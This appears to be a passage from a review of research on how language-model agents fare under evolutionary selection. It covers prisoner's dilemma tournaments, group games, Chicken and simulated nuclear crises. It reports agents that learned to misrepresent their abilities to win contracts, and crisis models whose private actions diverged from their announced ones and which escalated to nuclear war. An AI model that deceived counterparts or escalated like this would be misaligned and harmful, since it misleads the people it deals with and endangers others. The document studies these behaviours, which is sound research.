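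Unlike OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash adjusted to how long matches lasted. When matches were long, both models cooperated in more than 80 per cent of their moves, and GPT-4o-mini grew from two agents to three while Gemini stayed at two. When matches were very short, Gemini cooperated in only 2 per cent of its moves and grew from two agents to 16, while GPT-4o-mini cooperated in 96 per cent and died out. When matches had a 25 per cent chance of ending, the population did not change.

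Gemini, which adapted its play to the conditions, therefore won the short matches, while the type that behaved the same way in all conditions died out. But Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each of these conditions only once, and the two models' average scores in the short matches were close, at 2.21 and 2.17 points per move. As Gemini spread, it increasingly met copies of itself, and two defectors earn only 1 point each.

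The strategy most like a threat was Grim Trigger, which cooperates until its opponent defects once and then defects for the rest of the match. The number of agents using it rose from two to five in one tournament with long matches, but stayed at two in both of the other tournaments that included it.

### How often aggression takes over

Language models can make mistakes when they choose move by move, so in 2025 Willis, Du, Leibo and Luck had them write complete strategies, which were then turned into computer programs. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) used the same method on four newer models: OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. For each of three prompt styles, each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies. The programs played prisoner's dilemmas of 1,000 rounds, and in some matches random errors reversed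 10 per cent of moves.

The scores then went into a Moran process, which models a small population by repeatedly replacing one member with a copy of another, copying high scorers more often. Each population had 12 agents and evolved until they all had the same attitude. Zúñiga Bolívar ran this 500 times for each combination of model, prompt and starting population. If scores made no difference, an attitude's chance of taking over would equal its starting share.

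Three months later, Zúñiga Bolívar repeated the experiment in *Not a Monolith* (2026) with four Chinese models: DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.1. This time a single model turned all the strategies into programs, so differences in coding skill could not affect the comparison. The table gives the share of runs that ended with only aggressive agents. Each figure is an average over twelve combinations of model and prompt, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

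| Starting population | Errors | By chance alone | US models | Chinese models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 aggressive, 4 cooperative, 4 neutral | None | 33% | 13% (2–27) | 13% (1–23) |
| The same | 10% of moves | 33% | 29% (14–40) | 35% (25–44) |
| 8 aggressive, 2 cooperative, 2 neutral | None | 67% | 42% (12–65) | 42% (17–70) |
| The same | 10% of moves | 67% | 65% (52–77) | 68% (55–80) |

Without errors, selection works against aggression from both starting points. Cooperative strategies earn close to 3 per round against each other, while aggressive ones provoke retaliation and often earn much less. In equal populations of the US models, cooperation won most often in ten of the twelve combinations, and neutral strategies narrowly beat it in the other two. Cooperation led in only six combinations of the Chinese models, but many of these were near ties with neutral strategies. When Zúñiga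 Bolívar had another model retranslate a tenth of the strategies, cooperation led in nine.

Errors remove most of cooperation's advantage, because a cooperator that defects by accident can set off a round of retaliation with another cooperator, and both lose points. When errors occur and aggressive agents start in the majority, aggression wins more than half of the runs in every combination, but luck alone would give it 67 per cent. Among the US models, it beat that figure in three combinations, with 77, 73 and 70 per cent, and the 70 per cent result could easily be chance. Most of aggression's wins in these runs come from starting in the majority.

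The most uncompromising aggressive strategies were the most sensitive to errors. Qwen3-Max wrote them when given the plainest prompt, and they never cooperated. Starting from equal numbers, they took over in 1 per cent of runs without errors. With errors, they took over in 44 per cent of runs, more often than either alternative.

Aggressive strategies also did better when Claude Sonnet 4.6 criticised and rewrote its own strategies. They earned almost as much as the cooperative ones, and in games without errors that started with an aggressive majority, their chance of taking over rose from 12 to 59 per cent. A developer who asked a model only to improve its strategies could therefore reduce the disadvantage that had limited aggressive ones.

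A model's country of origin mattered less than which laboratory had built it. With the plainest prompt and no errors, an aggressive majority took over in 17 per cent of runs with Kimi K2.5 and 45 per cent with GLM-5.1, both Chinese models. But the Chinese and US averages were almost the same in three of the four rows.

### Groups in which selfishness wins

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found much worse results in larger groups. They had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini write 9,216 strategies for three games, with instructions to be selfish for half of them and to serve the group for the other half.

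In the public goods game, each contribution doubles in value and everyone shares it equally. In the collective risk game, everyone benefits if at least half the players contribute. In the third game, players harvest a shared resource that regrows unless they take too much too fast.

A simulated population of 512 users then chose which model to use and which kind of instructions to give it. After each set of games, a user compared results with one other user and might copy that user's choice. With payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1, the chance of copying was 50 per cent when the results were equal and 52.5 per cent when the other user had done better by 0.1. Over 2,000 generations, this slight bias produced large differences. The table shows welfare as the group's total payoff, on a scale from 0 (the worst possible) to 100 (the best).

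| | Selfish users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Selfish users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 60% | 65 | 89% | 4 |
| Collective risk | 82% | 57 | 91% | 23 |
| Shared resource | 44% | 91 | 81% | 15 |

Group size matters in the public goods game for two reasons. A player who contributes 1 gets back 0.5 in a group of four but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. Small groups also differ more from each other. If half of all users are cooperative, one in 16 groups of four has only cooperative members, who do very well. A group of 64 with no selfish members would practically never form.

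Selfish instructions did not always lead to selfish behaviour. When Willis and colleagues made users four times as sensitive to differences in payoff, 88 per cent of users in the small resource-sharing groups ended up with selfish instructions, yet welfare rose to 94. Most had chosen Gemini, whose strategies harvested with enough restraint to preserve the resource in groups of four, even under selfish instructions. In groups of 64, Gemini's strategies ruined the resource.

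### Why the results conflict

GPT-5.4 Mini took part in both Zúñiga Bolívar's paired matches and the group games, so the choice of models cannot fully explain their different results. In the paired matches it was the most cooperative of the four US models. In groups of 64, users who gave it selfish instructions made up 65 per cent of the population in the public goods game and 80 per cent in the collective risk game.

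One difference is retaliation. In a pair, an agent that stops cooperating hurts only the opponent that cheated it, and 1,000 rounds leave plenty of time for retaliation to have an effect. Players in the group games knew how many others had cooperated in the previous round but not which ones, and they played only 20 rounds. Anyone who retaliated punished the other cooperators along with the cheats.

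Willis and colleagues kept the games and the copying rule the same when they moved from four players to 64, so group size itself has an effect. The game also matters, because selfish users did well even in groups of four in the collective risk game, where any further contribution is wasted once half the players contribute.

The effect of the copying rule is less certain. The Moran process ran until one type had replaced the rest, while the 512 users kept switching and occasionally tried something new at random. Neither study tested both rules on the same game, and Zúñiga Bolívar did not settle how much of the conflict the difference in rules could explain.

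Higher stakes can also change which strategies spread by imitation. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), simulated players who copied one another moved towards constant defection as payoffs grew, because larger differences in payoff made successful strategies easier to copy. The language models became more cooperative over the same range of payoffs. High-stakes competition may therefore eliminate the kind of model that cooperates in a high-stakes test.

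### Deception without selection

Agents can also become more deceptive without any selection among them. Pilgrim and colleagues describe a case from 2026 in which Ying and co-authors had agents bid for contracts and rewrite their own instructions as they went. The agents began to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts, and deception became more common without any agent having to go bankrupt.

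This change belongs to the adaptation term of the Price equation, as did the change when AI companies weakened their promises. The spread of cheating would also belong there if agents learned it by watching a teammate get away with it, rather than inheriting a preference for it from successful ancestors. Removing the agents with the worst dispositions might then do little to stop the cheating, because agents that behave well on their own could learn it from those that remained.

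### Chicken without breeding

Most of these games test greed. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a player earns more by defecting whatever the other player does, so a defector, unlike a threat-maker, does not need to frighten its opponent. Even if selection filled a population with defectors, this would not show that selection favoured agents that make threats or prefer risk.

Selection experiments that put language models in Chicken or the hawk-dove game are hard to find. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues, 2026) came closest. It had ten openly available models play single rounds of Chicken against each other, but it did not copy the winners into a new generation. Two versions of IBM's Granite model never drove straight on and scored highest, with 87.5 and 87.3 out of 100. A third version drove straight on in 96 per cent of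 rounds and scored lowest, with 69.6.

This is consistent with the theory that a few daring players can do well, but suggests that this group already had too many of them. If a crash scores 0 and daring against an opponent that swerves scores 100, a model that nearly always dares would score about 70 when three in ten of its opponents also dare. Selection in this group would have made daring rarer until it scored as well as swerving. The opponents also could not recognise the daring model before choosing, so its reputation could not deter them.

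The same models ranked differently in a game where two firms choose how much to produce. Llama 3.3 70B, which competed aggressively, had the best score in that game and the second worst in Chicken. A customer who picked a model for its success in one game could end up with one that plays the other badly.

Agents can see each other's commitments in open-source games, where players submit programs that can read one another's code. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) simulated selection among three types of agent, all built on Kimi K2. A cooperative type did well in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where simple programs could reward cooperation and punish cheating. Another type took over in the Coin Game, which involves movement and timing that are harder to write into a program. These results show that visible code can support cooperation, but they don't cover cases where one program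 threatens another with a damaging fight.

### Threats in simulated nuclear crises

Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) tested threats directly, but without selection. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led nuclear-armed states through 21 simulated crises in which both sides moved at once. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's move, announced an intended action and then privately chose its real one. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and accidents occasionally made an action more violent than the model had chosen.

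Threats rarely worked. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent reduced its level of violence on the next turn only 25 per cent of the time, and only 18 per cent once nuclear weapons were in use. The models could choose from eight kinds of concession, from a minor one to complete surrender, but never chose any of them. In the hawk-dove contest with a prize of 4 and an injury cost of 10, attacking beats yielding only if the opponent yields more than 60 per cent of the time. A reduction in violence is less than a full retreat, so threat-makers would gain little against opponents like these.

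Restraint also failed when the rival could count on it. In crises without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually announced restraint and kept to it, and it lost all four of these games against other models. Its opponents expected it to stay restrained, so they treated escalation as safe. The table excludes the three games in which a model played itself.

| | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
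| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

With a deadline approaching, GPT-5.2 escalated far more and won most of its games. In one crisis it held back for 18 turns and then launched a large nuclear attack, which an accident turned into all-out war. Like Grafen's desperado, it became reckless when caution would mean certain defeat. The games with deadlines used different scenarios, so the deadlines may not explain the whole change, but anyone who tested GPT-5.2 only without deadlines would have misjudged it. Selecting the winners would have favoured Claude in the crises without deadlines and GPT-5.2 in those with them.

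At low levels of violence, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time. At the middle level, it went further than it had announced in 70 per cent of cases, so an opponent that believed these announcements would have underestimated it. This is the reverse of a bluff, in which a player threatens more than it will do.

Gemini tried to appear mad more often than the other models did. It discussed being unpredictable as a strategy on 29 per cent of its turns, and once wrote, "My reputation for unpredictability is a tool, not just a trait." This was partly due to its assigned role, since Payne had told the models that one state's leader was unpredictable. The strategy did not work well. Gemini's rivals distrusted it but did not back down, and it won only four of its twelve games against other models.

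Payne also argues that credibility can speed up a conflict, because two sides that believe each other's threats may both hurry to strike. The evidence is three games, each between two copies of the same model. The two copies of Claude found each other highly credible, turned to nuclear options on turn 4 and finished on turn 7. The two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other credible, but their game lasted all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. The two copies of Gemini trusted each other least and turned to nuclear options soonest, on turn 1. Mutual credibility may have sped up Claude's game, but the three games show no general pattern.

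The scoring may also have encouraged escalation. Every game had a winner, even when it reached all-out nuclear war, whereas a crash in Chicken is the worst result for both drivers. Models that treated nuclear war as a way to win were partly responding to this scoring.

Models have escalated in other crisis simulations too. Payne cites a 2024 study by Rivera and co-authors in which several models escalated in simpler conflicts. He also cites a study from that year by Lamparth and co-authors that compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and their choices depended heavily on how the researchers described the situation.
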